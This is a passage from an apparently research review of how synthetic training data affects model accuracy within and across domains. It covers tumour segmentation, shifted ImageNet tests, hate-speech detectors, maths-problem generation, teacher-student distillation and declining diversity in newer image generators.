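Most published studies test only one or a few volumes of synthetic data and compare them with real data alone. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 such studies of medical imaging in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, published in *JMIR AI*. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised accuracy by a median of 4.3%, relative to the real-only result. Precision, the proportion of positive results that are correct, rose by 7.8%, and recall, the proportion of true cases found, by 5.3%. For outlining organs or lesions, the usual score for overlap with the correct outline rose by only 1.2%. Training on synthetic images alone lowered that score by 10.2%.

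These medians are good evidence that researchers often find synthetic images useful. They can't show whether a larger amount would have hurt, because each study chose its own volume. Many studies used equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The ImageNet sweep also found a gain at that ratio, but larger ratios of synthetic to real images did harm. Fifty of the 160 studies did not report a ratio.

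Comparing studies that used different ratios would not solve the problem. A study with ten synthetic images per real one may have had very little real data, and synthetic data helps most when real data is scarce. High ratios could then look safe, or even beneficial, even when a lower ratio would have given better results in the same study. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues did not combine results by ratio because the studies used ratios in such different ways.

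The review's method could also hide a peak within a single study. The review paired each synthetic result with a real-only result from the same task, dataset and model, but did not list the ratio as a matching criterion. If a study tested several volumes, the review may have averaged their results. In a separate summary of which ratios researchers use, it kept only the best-performing ratio from each study. This prevents studies with many ratios from dominating the count, but leaves out the volumes that did harm. The full set of ratios is in the supplementary data.

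The medians have other weaknesses. More than 80% of the studies lacked complete information on sample size or variation, so the review could not give more weight to more precise results. Only 38% of the studies had a low overall risk of bias. Researchers may also be less likely to publish when synthetic data fails to help.

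## Experiments that test in and out of the training domain

Most of the experiments described so far used only one kind of test, and the two wireless experiments differed in too many other ways to compare. To show whether a new domain changes the effect of synthetic data, a study should train one model and test it on both held-out data from the training domain and data from another domain.

### Tumour scans from other hospitals

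In *Scaling Tumor Segmentation*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline pancreatic tumours on CT scans, using between 60 and 3,159 real scans from a private collection at Johns Hopkins. They repeated each run with synthetic data added, at three times the volume of the real data. The in-domain test used 2,017 other scans from the same collection, and the external test used PANORAMA, a collection from other hospitals. The table shows Dice scores, which measure how well the network's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (a perfect match).

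| Real scans | In-domain, real only | In-domain, real plus synthetic | External, real only | External, real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 6.6 | 42.7 |
| 120 | 51.0 | 56.5 | 22.6 | 45.5 |
| 435 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| 1,500 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 38.4 | 52.6 |
| 3,159 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 41.2 | 53.5 |

When there were few real scans, adding synthetic tumours improved results in both the in-domain and external tests. By 1,500 real scans, the in-domain gain had disappeared, but the external gain was still 14 points. In the external test, training on 60 real scans with synthetic tumours gave better results than training on 3,159 real scans without them.

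Other in-domain measures suggest some harm at the largest size. The score for tumour boundary accuracy fell from 54.3 to 51.2, and the share of early tumours the network found fell from 58.6% to 50.0%. Chen and colleagues write that synthetic data consistently improved the results, which is largely true of the external test but not of the in-domain one. However, the percentages imply only about 70 early tumours, so the network missed about six more than before. Every figure comes from a single training run. Chance could explain the small in-domain drops, but it could hardly explain an external gain of at least 12 points at all eight sizes tested.

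Once real scans were plentiful, the in-domain Dice score stayed between 59 and 60 with or without synthetic data. This flat score isn't by itself evidence of harm, because something else may limit it, such as uncertainty about where a tumour ends. The external score started much lower and had more room to rise.

The synthetic-to-real ratio is uncertain too, because the method description doesn't specify whether the synthetic set shrank along with the real one or stayed at three times the full collection. If it stayed that size, the ratio in the smallest run would have been about 158, not 3.

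### Why the external score might rise more

One possible reason is wider coverage, since a new hospital's scans are less likely to look unfamiliar if the training data include more kinds of patient, scanner and tumour. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this diversification. They describe an experiment in which simulated pictures of military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real pictures to learn from, and more variation among the simulated pictures improved it further.

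Synthetic data may also weaken shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a hospital scans most of its cancer patients on one machine and most healthy people on another. A network could then learn to recognise the machine instead of the tumour. An in-domain test would not expose the mistake, because its scans share the same pattern. Adding synthetic tumours to scans from both machines would break that pattern.

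Alternatively, the synthetic data may be closer to the target domain than the real training data are. In the domain-shift theorem, that is enough for a high share of synthetic data to help, even if the generator has faults.

All of these could apply to the tumour experiment. Chen and colleagues used DiffTumor, a generator from *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) that draws a tumour into a real CT scan of a healthy organ. Its library of healthy scans spans different ages, nationalities and scanning protocols. Chen and colleagues recommend using healthy scans from outside sources. If they did so here, the network trained on real anatomy and scanner characteristics from other hospitals, and only the tumours were synthetic. Adding the same healthy scans without tumours would show how much the scans contribute on their own.

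*FreeTumor* (2025) leaves the same question open. It reports better tumour segmentation than baseline models, including on datasets the segmentation model had not trained on. But its method also adds large numbers of unlabelled scans from various sources to training, and some of the benefit may come from those scans.

### Sketches, cartoons and ordinary photographs

Image classification gives a better view of nearness, because researchers have built several shifted versions of ImageNet. Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), tested classifiers on four of them:

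- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, collected in much the same way as the originals.
- ImageNet-A has real photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong.
- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions.

Each classifier was trained on either real photographs or synthetic images alone, so the experiment shows what a classifier learns from each kind, but not what happens when synthetic images are added to a real training set. Stable Diffusion generated the synthetic images in the table from three kinds of prompt. "Captions" combined the class name with a description of one of ImageNet's training photographs. "Templates" put the class name into one of 80 stock phrases. "Name only" used just the class name, with a high guidance scale that made the output more uniform.

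| Training images | V2 | A | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million real | 66.7% | 15.6% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| 1 million synthetic, captions | 45.3% | 7.2% | 19.5% | 35.7% |
| 1 million synthetic, templates | 40.4% | 5.1% | 33.5% | 52.9% |
| 64 million synthetic, captions | 55.0% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 53.2% |
| 64 million synthetic, templates | 49.6% | 11.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| 64 million synthetic, name only | 26.9% | 3.2% | 18.0% | 28.9% |

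Training on template images gave far lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than training on the same number of real photographs, but higher accuracy on sketches and renditions. Which of the two synthetic sets did better also depended on the test. On ImageNet's validation photographs, training on 1.3 million caption images gave 55.0% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the same number of template images, but the template images gave much higher accuracy on ImageNet-R.

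The wording of the templates probably explains much of this. They come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and several describe a sketch, a cartoon or a tattoo. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist of such pictures, so the generator was producing examples in the same styles as the test images.

A general increase in variety explains the result less well. On Fan and colleagues' diversity measure, the template images scored only slightly higher than the caption images, 0.79 against 0.76, yet they led by 17 points on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, 64 million template images did worse than one million real photographs, although a general gain in robustness should have helped there too.

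Similarity of style may not be the whole explanation. The captions describe ImageNet's photographs, but training on 64 million images generated from them still gave higher accuracy on ImageNet-R than training on the full set of 1.3 million real photographs (53.2% versus 42.2%), and accuracy on sketches was a point higher. Stable Diffusion was trained on a much broader collection than ImageNet, so its images may have contained useful information about what each object looks like in other settings. The larger number of images may also have helped.

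Models trained on the name-only images did worse than models trained on real photographs on every test, even with 64 million images. The name-only images had the highest affinity of the three sets, meaning that a classifier trained on real data most often agreed with their labels, but they were also the least diverse, and the high affinity did not make up for that. The synthetic data hurt results both near and far from the training domain, though here it replaced the real data instead of adding to it.

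Accuracy levelled off on all of these tests, not just the distant ones. Going from 1 million to 4 million template images raised accuracy by 7 points on ImageNet-V2 and 13.5 on ImageNet-R, but going from 4 million to 64 million added only 2 to 3 points on each. Fan and colleagues suspect that the classifier was too small to absorb more data, and a larger one kept improving for longer on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The number of training steps also grew much more slowly than the number of images. A plateau on a cross-domain test may therefore be due to model size or training length rather than the change of domain.

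### Classes the generators could not draw

Fan and colleagues compared kinds of training data by fitting a power law, in which the test loss is proportional to *D*<sup>−*k*</sup> for *D* training images. The larger the exponent *k*, the more the loss falls as data is added. If *k* is 0.3, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 19%, and if *k* is 0, adding data doesn't change the loss.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, synthetic images had a clearly lower *k* than real ones. When Fan and colleagues fitted the law to each of the 1,000 classes separately, the results varied greatly. For some classes, such as ox and station wagon, synthetic images improved accuracy faster than real ones. For others, such as vine snake, accuracy was poor and hardly rose with volume because the generator did not depict the class correctly.

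For each of three generators (Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse), Fan and colleagues list 40 classes that it has trouble drawing correctly. Night snake, eastern hog-nosed snake, European green lizard, tape player and keyboard space bar appear on all three lists. They consider this inability to draw certain classes the main reason that training on synthetic images gave much lower in-domain accuracy than training on real ones. These generators are now old, and newer ones may well draw classes such as tape player correctly.

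The same fault should also do harm in a new domain if the class appears there. On ImageNet-R, the benefit of having the right style outweighed any harm from the fault. A cross-domain gain is an average over classes, so some classes can get worse even when the average improves.

Fan and colleagues did mix real and synthetic images in a separate experiment with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. Each caption had a real image and a synthetic one, and training picked one of the two at random each time. They then tested the model on 15 other image collections without further training. With 1 million captions, adding synthetic images raised average accuracy from 9.9% to 16.5%. With 371 million, it made almost no difference to the average, 66.1% against 65.7%, but individual collections moved in opposite directions:

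| Collection | 1 million captions, real only | 1 million, real plus synthetic | 371 million, real only | 371 million, real plus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5.4% | 9.4% | 50.1% | 56.8% |
| Flowers | 5.0% | 8.9% | 67.0% | 61.6% |

None of the 15 collections shares its source with CLIP's training data, so all of them are loosely cross-domain tests. The same synthetic images helped on one collection and hurt on another once real data were plentiful, so knowing that a test is cross-domain is not enough to predict the effect of synthetic data.

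### Hate speech and shortcuts

Hate-speech detectors tend to learn shortcuts. If nearly every training post that mentions a certain religion is hateful, a detector can score well in-domain by flagging any post that names the religion, but it will fail on a dataset where people discuss that religion politely.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) addresses this with about 364,000 synthetic posts, generated so that the group a post mentions does not predict the expressions used about it, and individual phrases do not predict the class. Adding these posts improved detection of unfamiliar expressions without lowering in-domain performance. This is consistent with the posts weakening shortcuts, which do not hurt in-domain performance but fail elsewhere. However, adding so many posts also increases variety, which could also explain the improvement. A stricter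 test would compare these posts with an equally large and varied synthetic set that kept the original correlations.

An older study, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), found that synthetic posts improved detection both within and across datasets, even though they weren't designed to break correlations. It used several datasets of 6,000 to 53,000 labelled posts, of which only 1,000 to 6,000 were hateful. For each dataset, one generator produced hateful posts and another produced harmless ones. The experiments added as many as 240,000 synthetic posts, about 5 to 40 for every real one, and tested the detectors on held-out posts from the same dataset and on the other datasets.

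These generators worked from one dataset at a time, so they had no direct access to the others. Nearness to the target is therefore a less likely explanation than in the tumour experiment, although the underlying language model had been trained on much other text. Class balance is a more likely confounder, because hateful posts were rare in the real data but made up half of the synthetic data. That alone can make a detector more likely to flag hate, which may help on any dataset where it had been missing too many hateful posts.

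Casula and Tonelli (2023), however, concluded in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* that the benefit of adding generated posts was unreliable. They compared several ways of generating posts on four widely used English datasets, and also ran the detectors on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each test one ability. The generated posts also had unpredictable effects on lexical bias, the tendency to judge a post by particular words. Synthetic text can evidently strengthen such a shortcut as well as weaken it, because a generator that has learned to associate a group's name with hate will repeat that association throughout its output.

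*PersonaHate* (2026) tries to build variety in from the start by prompting language models to write as many different personas and combining the output of several models. This widens the range of styles and reduces dependence on any one model's patterns. Detectors trained on the resulting data performed strongly across datasets and came close to much larger commercial models. These results give some support to the coverage explanation, but they don't by themselves show whether coverage, balance or volume produced the improvement.

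### When maths practice does not transfer

Synthetic data can greatly raise in-domain accuracy and still do little elsewhere. *MuggleMath* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) showed this with GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 altered each training problem in five ways, such as changing the numbers, introducing fractions or adding a condition, and wrote the solutions. Simple rules removed solutions that were too long or had no final answer, but nothing checked whether the remaining answers were right.

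Adding about 30,000 of these problems raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B, a small language model, from 41.6% to 57.0% on GSM8K. Accuracy kept rising up to about 12 synthetic problems for each original one, with no sign of an in-domain decline. For this model, each doubling of the altered problems added about 6.8 points, close to the estimated 6.6 points from doubling the human-written ones.

The same training brought only marginal gains on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training on altered MATH problems greatly improved results on MATH but had little effect on GSM8K.

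To find the reason, Li and colleagues mapped the problems using LLaMA-2's internal representations of them. The altered GSM8K problems lay very close to the originals and far from the MATH problems, so the alterations had added variety only within the region that GSM8K already covered. Li and colleagues conclude that the original problems need to span more subjects. This is plausible, but GSM8K and MATH also differ in difficulty, style of answer and the mathematics they require, and the distances can't show which of these differences prevented the transfer.

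The quality of the solutions greatly affected in-domain accuracy. LLaMA-2 7B reached 56.6% on GSM8K when trained on solutions from GPT-4, but only 46.7% when trained on a set of about the same size from GPT-3.5. Havrilla's earlier survey had suggested that quality helps in-domain and diversity helps outside the training domain.

### Two experiments that disagree about diversity

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea directly. A language model, Gemma-2 27B, generated variations of 7,500 MATH training problems, and a smaller model, Gemma-2 9B, attempted each new problem 16 times. The researchers kept only the problems that the smaller model solved in 10% to 90% of its attempts, and trained that model on its own successful solutions.

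The trained model was tested on held-out MATH problems and on AIME, a harder competition. MATH takes some of its problems from competitions that include AIME, so the two tests differ more in difficulty than in subject. The AIME score was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 96 attempts.

In SPARQ, "quality" means difficulty, which is quite different from affinity. A problem's score is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, so a problem solved 20% of the time scores 0.8. When a stronger model checked the problems, the harder ones were more likely to have a wrong reference answer. "Diversity" is the number of different mathematical skills that a set of problems requires.

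In the first experiment, the researchers compared four ways of generating problems. The simplest, which varied randomly chosen MATH problems, raised accuracy from 38% to 47% on MATH and from 20% to 25% on AIME. The most elaborate method targeted difficult problems and unusual combinations of skills. Its usable problems covered about 3,000 skill combinations, compared with 2,000 for the simplest method, but it reached only 44% on MATH and also did worse on AIME. Steering towards diversity alone did not beat the simplest method either.

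The second experiment took the pool of problems from the simple method and filtered it in different ways, keeping the number of training examples equal. With about 32,000 examples, the results were:

| Filter | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Up to 3 points below the combined filter | 19% |
| Diversity only | Below quality only | 25% |
| Quality only | Above diversity only | Below diversity only |
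| Quality and diversity combined | 45.5% | About the same as diversity only |

Here diversity alone did help on the unfamiliar problems. Randomly selected synthetic examples raised MATH accuracy by several points over the model without synthetic data but left AIME accuracy at 19%, about where it had started. So part of the in-domain gain did not transfer until the researchers chose the examples for variety.

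The two experiments probably disagree because they held different things constant. The first compared methods that had generated the same number of problems, but the simple method yielded more usable training examples. The elaborate method's problems were more diverse, but more of them were faulty because it tended to build on its hardest problems, many of which were already faulty. The second experiment removed the differences in data volume and error rate, so it is the better test of diversity.

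Even so, its evidence is limited. The advantage of diversity became clear only when the model had at least 16 attempts, so this result does not show that diversity makes a single answer more accurate. A year's AIME exams contain 30 problems, so a six-point gap could amount to about two problems unless the test pooled many years.

### How to separate the explanations

Synthetic data could improve cross-domain accuracy by widening coverage, weakening shortcuts, or being close to the target domain, so a gain alone does not identify the cause. These explanations differ in where the gain should appear and what should remove it.

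| Explanation | Where accuracy should rise | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | In many unfamiliar domains | Equal numbers of synthetic examples, with more or less variety |
| Weaker shortcuts | Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | The same variety, with the misleading correlation kept or broken |
| Nearness to the target | Only in domains that the synthetic data resemble | The same generator, with and without data or prompts from the target |

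A single external test set can't distinguish these patterns. The ImageNet results were more informative than the tumour results partly because they included four shifted test sets, and the template images helped on only two of them. A tumour study could test on several outside hospitals and leave one hospital's healthy scans out of the generator's material. If the gain disappeared at that hospital but not at the others, it probably depended on the synthetic images being near the test hospital's own scans.

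Researchers can also estimate how close synthetic data is to the target domain before training, using the classifier check that Ben-David and colleagues used to measure mismatch. If a classifier separates synthetic examples from target examples less accurately than it separates real training examples from target examples, the synthetic data is probably closer to the target.

If in-domain accuracy has already reached a ceiling, as it may have for the tumour scans, synthetic data can't raise it, and we can learn little about diversity by comparing the in-domain and external tests. Starting with fewer real examples would leave room for improvement in both. The study should then vary the synthetic-to-real ratio and repeat each run several times, because accuracy on the two tests may peak at different ratios, as it did in the original *RF-Diffusion* experiments.

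## Experiments on where added diversity stops helping

A generator repeats itself more the longer it runs, so each batch of synthetic data adds less variety than the one before. Suppose a generator can make 1,000 kinds of example, each equally likely on every draw. The chance that *n* draws all miss a particular kind is (1 − 1/1,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*n*/1,000</sup>. The first 1,000 draws produce about 632 kinds, while the 2,000 draws after the 3,000th add only about 43 new ones.

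Real generators favour some kinds over others, which slows this down. If half of the kinds account for 90% of the draws, the generator soon covers that half but takes much longer to cover the rest.

| Draws | Kinds covered, all equally likely | Kinds covered, half of them rare | Share of 1,500 real kinds covered, all equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 51% | 42% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 60% | 52% |
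| 3,000 | 95% | 72% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 82% | 66% |

Covering 99% of the generator's kinds takes about 4,600 draws when they are equally likely, and about 19,600 when half are rare.

The last column shows the case where real data contain 1,500 kinds and the generator can make only 1,000 of them, so it misses at least a third however long it runs. More draws will eventually produce the rare kinds among those 1,000, but the other 500 require a different generator or new material for the same one.

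A model's accuracy may not follow this curve. Some kinds of examples affect test accuracy more than others, and leftover bias can flatten accuracy while variety is still growing, as in the pooled-average model. To show that a lack of variety causes a plateau, an experiment has to control the generator's inputs.

### Drawing more answers to the same questions

Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, ran an experiment much like the coverage example. They trained a smaller model (the student) on a large language model's (the teacher's) answers to graduate-level exam questions. The teacher and the questions (1,833 in mathematics and 2,010 in physics) stayed fixed, while the number of answers per question, *r*, varied from 1 to 32. They kept only answers that matched the known correct result, so wrong labels can explain little of the results below.

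They derive a formula for the student's accuracy from the idea of coverage, with small units of skill in place of kinds of example:

1. Let *q* be the chance that one round of answers, with one answer per question, shows the student a particular skill. The student learns the skill as soon as it appears once.
2. After *r* rounds, the chance that the skill has not yet appeared is (1 − *q*)<sup>*r*</sup>. The student's accuracy therefore falls short of its ceiling, *P*<sub>∞</sub>, by the combined value of the skills still missing.
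3. If every skill were equally likely, this gap would shrink exponentially, as in the coverage example. Guo and colleagues assume instead that many skills are rare, with the density of skills near a small *q* proportional to *q*<sup>*α*−1</sup>.
4. For large *r*, (1 − *q*)<sup>*r*</sup> is close to e<sup>−*rq*</sup>. Adding this up over all the skills gives a gap proportional to ∫ *q*<sup>*α*−1</sup> e<sup>−*rq*</sup> d*q*, which is proportional to *r*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

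The result is:

*P*(*r*) ≈ *P*<sub>∞</sub> − *A* × *r*<sup>−*α*</sup>

*A* is a constant. If *α* is 0.5, for example, four times as many answers halve the remaining gap.

Guo and colleagues present this as a version of the rectified scaling law, an existing formula for how a language model's error falls during fine-tuning:

*L*(*D*) = *B*/(*D*<sub>*l*</sub> + *D*<sup>*β*</sup>) + *E*

Here *D* is the amount of training data, *B* and *β* are constants, *E* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *D*<sub>*l*</sub> represents what the model had already learned. Their formula replaces *D* with *r* and sets *D*<sub>*l*</sub>, the term that distinguishes the rectified law, to zero. This leaves an ordinary power law with a ceiling. The ceiling also has a different meaning, since it depends on what the student can learn from the fixed questions and teacher.

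The table gives the student's accuracy at the two largest budgets.

| Teacher | Student | Maths, 16 answers | Maths, 32 answers | Physics, 16 answers | Physics, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 39.8% | 42.4% | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 32.9% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 34.0% | 26.9% | 26.7% |

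With the weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy had nearly or completely stopped rising. The student model Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at 34% in maths, although the teacher scored about 47%. The student's limits can't fully explain this, because it reached 38.6% with the stronger teacher. This supports the idea that the teacher limits how far accuracy can rise, though the stronger teacher's answers may also have been better explained rather than more varied.

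With DeepSeek-V3.1 there is no clear plateau. Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of about 1.9 points in maths each time the number of answers doubled, including 1.9 from the last doubling. Each extra answer added less than the one before, but the ceiling is an inference from the formula. When Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to budgets of up to 16 answers and used it to predict the result for 32, the average error was 0.45 points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, was off by 0.54 points.

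### New questions or new answers

Training sets of the same size can differ in how many questions they cover and how many answers they include for each. In maths, 8 answers to every question, 16 answers to half of them and 32 answers to a quarter of them all give about 14,700 training examples. Guo and colleagues found that using the full set of questions worked best at every training set size in physics. In maths, the choice made little difference for small training sets, but the full set of questions worked best for large ones.

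The contrast was sharper with a mixed collection of science, technology and mathematics questions. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of questions grew to 320,000 with one answer each, but barely changed when the number of questions stayed at 80,000 or 160,000 and more answers were drawn.

This is good evidence that the questions limited the useful variety. But each new question was a real one with a known correct answer, so adding questions also meant adding real data. When the teacher wrote the new questions by varying existing ones, they helped only when they made the training set larger. At equal size, more answers to the original questions worked better. Errors in the generated questions may have contributed to this result, since the teacher also had to supply the correct answers.

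Changing how the teacher answered did not help either. Guo and colleagues tried eight variations in maths, such as choosing the answers that differed most from one another, or asking the teacher to answer as a briefly described imaginary person (a persona). The variations' average scores across all budgets ranged from 0.99 points below plain sampling to 0.35 points above it.

Even dropping the check for correctness made little difference. In physics, dropping it raised the share of wrong answers from 3.3% to 43.2%, yet the best accuracy rose by 0.31 points. The check had excluded questions that the teacher rarely got right, so dropping it also added questions. When the questions were kept the same, 15.4% of the answers were wrong and accuracy fell by 0.51 points. Wider coverage may therefore have offset some of the harm from the wrong answers.

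### Plateaus in other language experiments

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, report a plateau at a far larger scale. Their system, SynthLLM, writes maths questions based on web pages, and another model writes the answers, which are not checked. They fine-tuned three Llama models on up to 7.4 million examples and fitted the rectified scaling law to the models' error on MATH, a set of competition problems. They conclude that gains begin to diminish at about 300 billion tokens.

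That figure is an extrapolation. The largest training set had 4.5 billion tokens, and the supposed plateau is at about 67 times that size. A web summary of Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM* presents the figure as a finding without mentioning that it is extrapolated.

Extrapolating the curves to 4 trillion tokens also gives a doubtful result, with the 3-billion-parameter model ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model by 84.4% to 83.2%. In the largest actual run, the larger model led by 71.3% to 60.0%. The formula may well describe the range that Qin and colleagues tested, but it is weak evidence for where the gains stop.

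In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Qin and colleagues used different methods to generate up to 300,000 questions from only 2,000 web documents. Accuracy soon stopped improving when they rephrased existing questions or rewrote them with personas. It kept improving up to the largest size with SynthLLM's main method, which extracts mathematical concepts from the documents and generates questions that combine them, within one document or across several.

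So a small source can yield more useful synthetic data if the generator recombines its contents instead of rewording them. However, the comparison gave recombination an advantage, because the other methods started from about 6,500 questions found in the documents rather than from the documents themselves. The finding also doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' result on generated questions, since Qin and colleagues did not test whether extra answers to the same questions would have worked as well.

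Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, found a plateau much earlier. They showed a language model a few example maths problems and asked it to write new ones. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks levelled off at around 50,000 to 100,000 problems. Personas helped when there were fewer than 5,000 problems, but accuracy then levelled off at about the same value.

Jung and colleagues' own method selects problems that would affect a model's training in different ways. For every new problem, it computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that problem would change the parameters of a small model. It then groups problems with similar gradients and keeps a new one only if it belongs to one of the smaller groups. With this method, accuracy kept improving beyond 100,000 problems, up to a million. They tested the simpler methods only up to 100,000, so accuracy with those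 could also keep rising slowly.

Pre-training shows a similar contrast between one style of text and many. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) trained models on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text. Synthetic text in a textbook or question-and-answer style gave models an early lead over those trained on web text alone, but the lead then tended to stop growing. With BeyondWeb, their own mixture of styles and formats, the lead kept growing. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks with BeyondWeb, compared with 58.6% for textbooks, 58.4% for questions and answers, and 56.6% for web text alone.

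Repetition could explain the textbook plateau. The textbook collection contained about 27 billion tokens, but the largest model needed 72 billion, so it trained on each textbook more than twice. A smaller model that trained for longer repeated the collection about 15 times. BeyondWeb was also made from better web pages than the question-and-answer text was, so the two differ in more than variety of style. Maini and colleagues work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have an interest in the result.

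### Why better-looking images can be less varied

The contrast between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Qwen generator as sources of training images is part of a wider trend. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made 500 images per class for 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. The table shows results for six of the generators. A classifier trained on the same number of real photographs scored 73.0%.

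| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer generators mostly produced worse training data, though the decline was uneven. Those that scored higher on standard tests of following prompts also tended to produce worse data.

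A class name such as "goldfish" leaves the generator to fill in almost everything else about the picture, including the setting, the angle and the number of fish. Newer generators tend to fill in these details the same way each time, with one sharp object in the middle of a plain or blurred background. Such images look good and match the prompt, so training a generator to please people probably encourages them.

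Two measurements, coverage and density, support this account. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one synthetic image close to them, and density measures how closely synthetic images cluster around real ones. Many of the generators that produced poor training data had high density and low coverage, as would be expected of a generator that makes only a few kinds of image but makes them well. Others, including Stable Diffusion XL, scored low on both, so their images had also drifted away from real photographs.

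Prompts that described real photographs in two or three sentences recovered part of the loss. They raised both coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with class names. The generators that relied on detailed prompts gained less from extra images when 100 descriptions per class were used for five images each than when every image had a new description.

These prompts came from the real training photographs, so they passed information about real variety to the generator. A developer with few real photographs could not do this. The descriptions also did little to improve fine texture, which remained unrealistic, so the newer generators fell short on affinity as well as diversity.

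### What a generator adds to its own training data

A generator cannot add information to the data it learned from, but its output may be new to a classifier that has never seen those data. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer would do better to use the generator's training data directly.

They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. For each of five recognition tasks, they built one training set by generating images and another by searching LAION-2B for real images of the same classes. They filtered both sets the same way and used each set to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows results for recognising types of aircraft, after training a simple final classifier on real labelled photographs.

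| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9% |
| Synthetic | 139,000 | 68.7% |
| Synthetic | 250,000 | 70.7% |
| Synthetic | 500,000 | About 72% |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | About 72% |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7% |

On the aircraft task, it took about 33 times as many synthetic images to match a small set of retrieved ones. Accuracy was still rising at 500,000 synthetic images, but aircraft were the only task on which adding more kept helping. For textures, accuracy peaked at 110,000 synthetic images and then fell. For ImageNet, flowers and cars, adding more synthetic images lowered CLIP's accuracy when it had not been trained on any of the task's own photographs.

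Geng and colleagues also added synthetic aircraft images to the 139,000 retrieved ones, and accuracy fell well below the level reached with the retrieved images alone. The synthetic images often showed the wrong number of engines or wheels, details that distinguish one type of aircraft from another. Lack of variety does not explain the drop, because the training set still included the retrieved images.

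To test this, they used the generator to distort retrieved photographs, adding its typical blurs and smears but keeping the main content. Any amount of distortion lowered accuracy on aircraft. But heavily distorted photographs with the right engines in the right places were still better training data than fully synthetic images. So both the blurs and smears and the incorrect details made the synthetic images worse training data.

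Retrieval works only when the generator's training data are available. If they are private, as medical records often are, the generator may be the only way to use them. The experiment used a generator from 2022, and later ones may produce more accurate images of aircraft.

The limit on information does not determine how much a model learns from the data. A generator can present the same information in a form that is easier to learn, as SynthLLM may do when it combines concepts from several documents. It can also add knowledge from its own training. Maini and colleagues kept half of a web collection and replaced the other half with continuations written by a language model. Training on this mix gave an average accuracy of 46.2%, the same as training on the full real collection, while repeating the real half gave 45.5%. They note that the language model had been trained on far more text than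 this collection, so it may have supplied facts missing from the real half.

### Varied conditions and several generators

If the generation conditions limit variety, changing them should change where the gains level off. Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, tested this in object detection, where a model finds and names the objects in an image. They started with 32 to 512 real images and generated ten synthetic ones for each. They generated some of these from a text prompt alone and others from a prompt and a layout, which was an outline of the edges in a real image.

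Text prompts alone worked better than adding layouts from the small training set, probably because those layouts limited the generator to a few arrangements. Adding layouts worked better when they came from a larger and more varied set of real images, and synthetic data then improved the usual detection score by an average of 34% over real data alone.

But the varied layouts came from real images that the detector had not otherwise trained on, so they added new information about real scenes. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this expands the source. A fairer baseline would also train on those extra images. Trabucco and colleagues also report that accuracy rose steadily with the number of synthetic images when they fixed the shares of real and synthetic data in training. The plateau therefore lay beyond the volumes they tested, though a fixed share also keeps over-reliance on synthetic data from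 growing.

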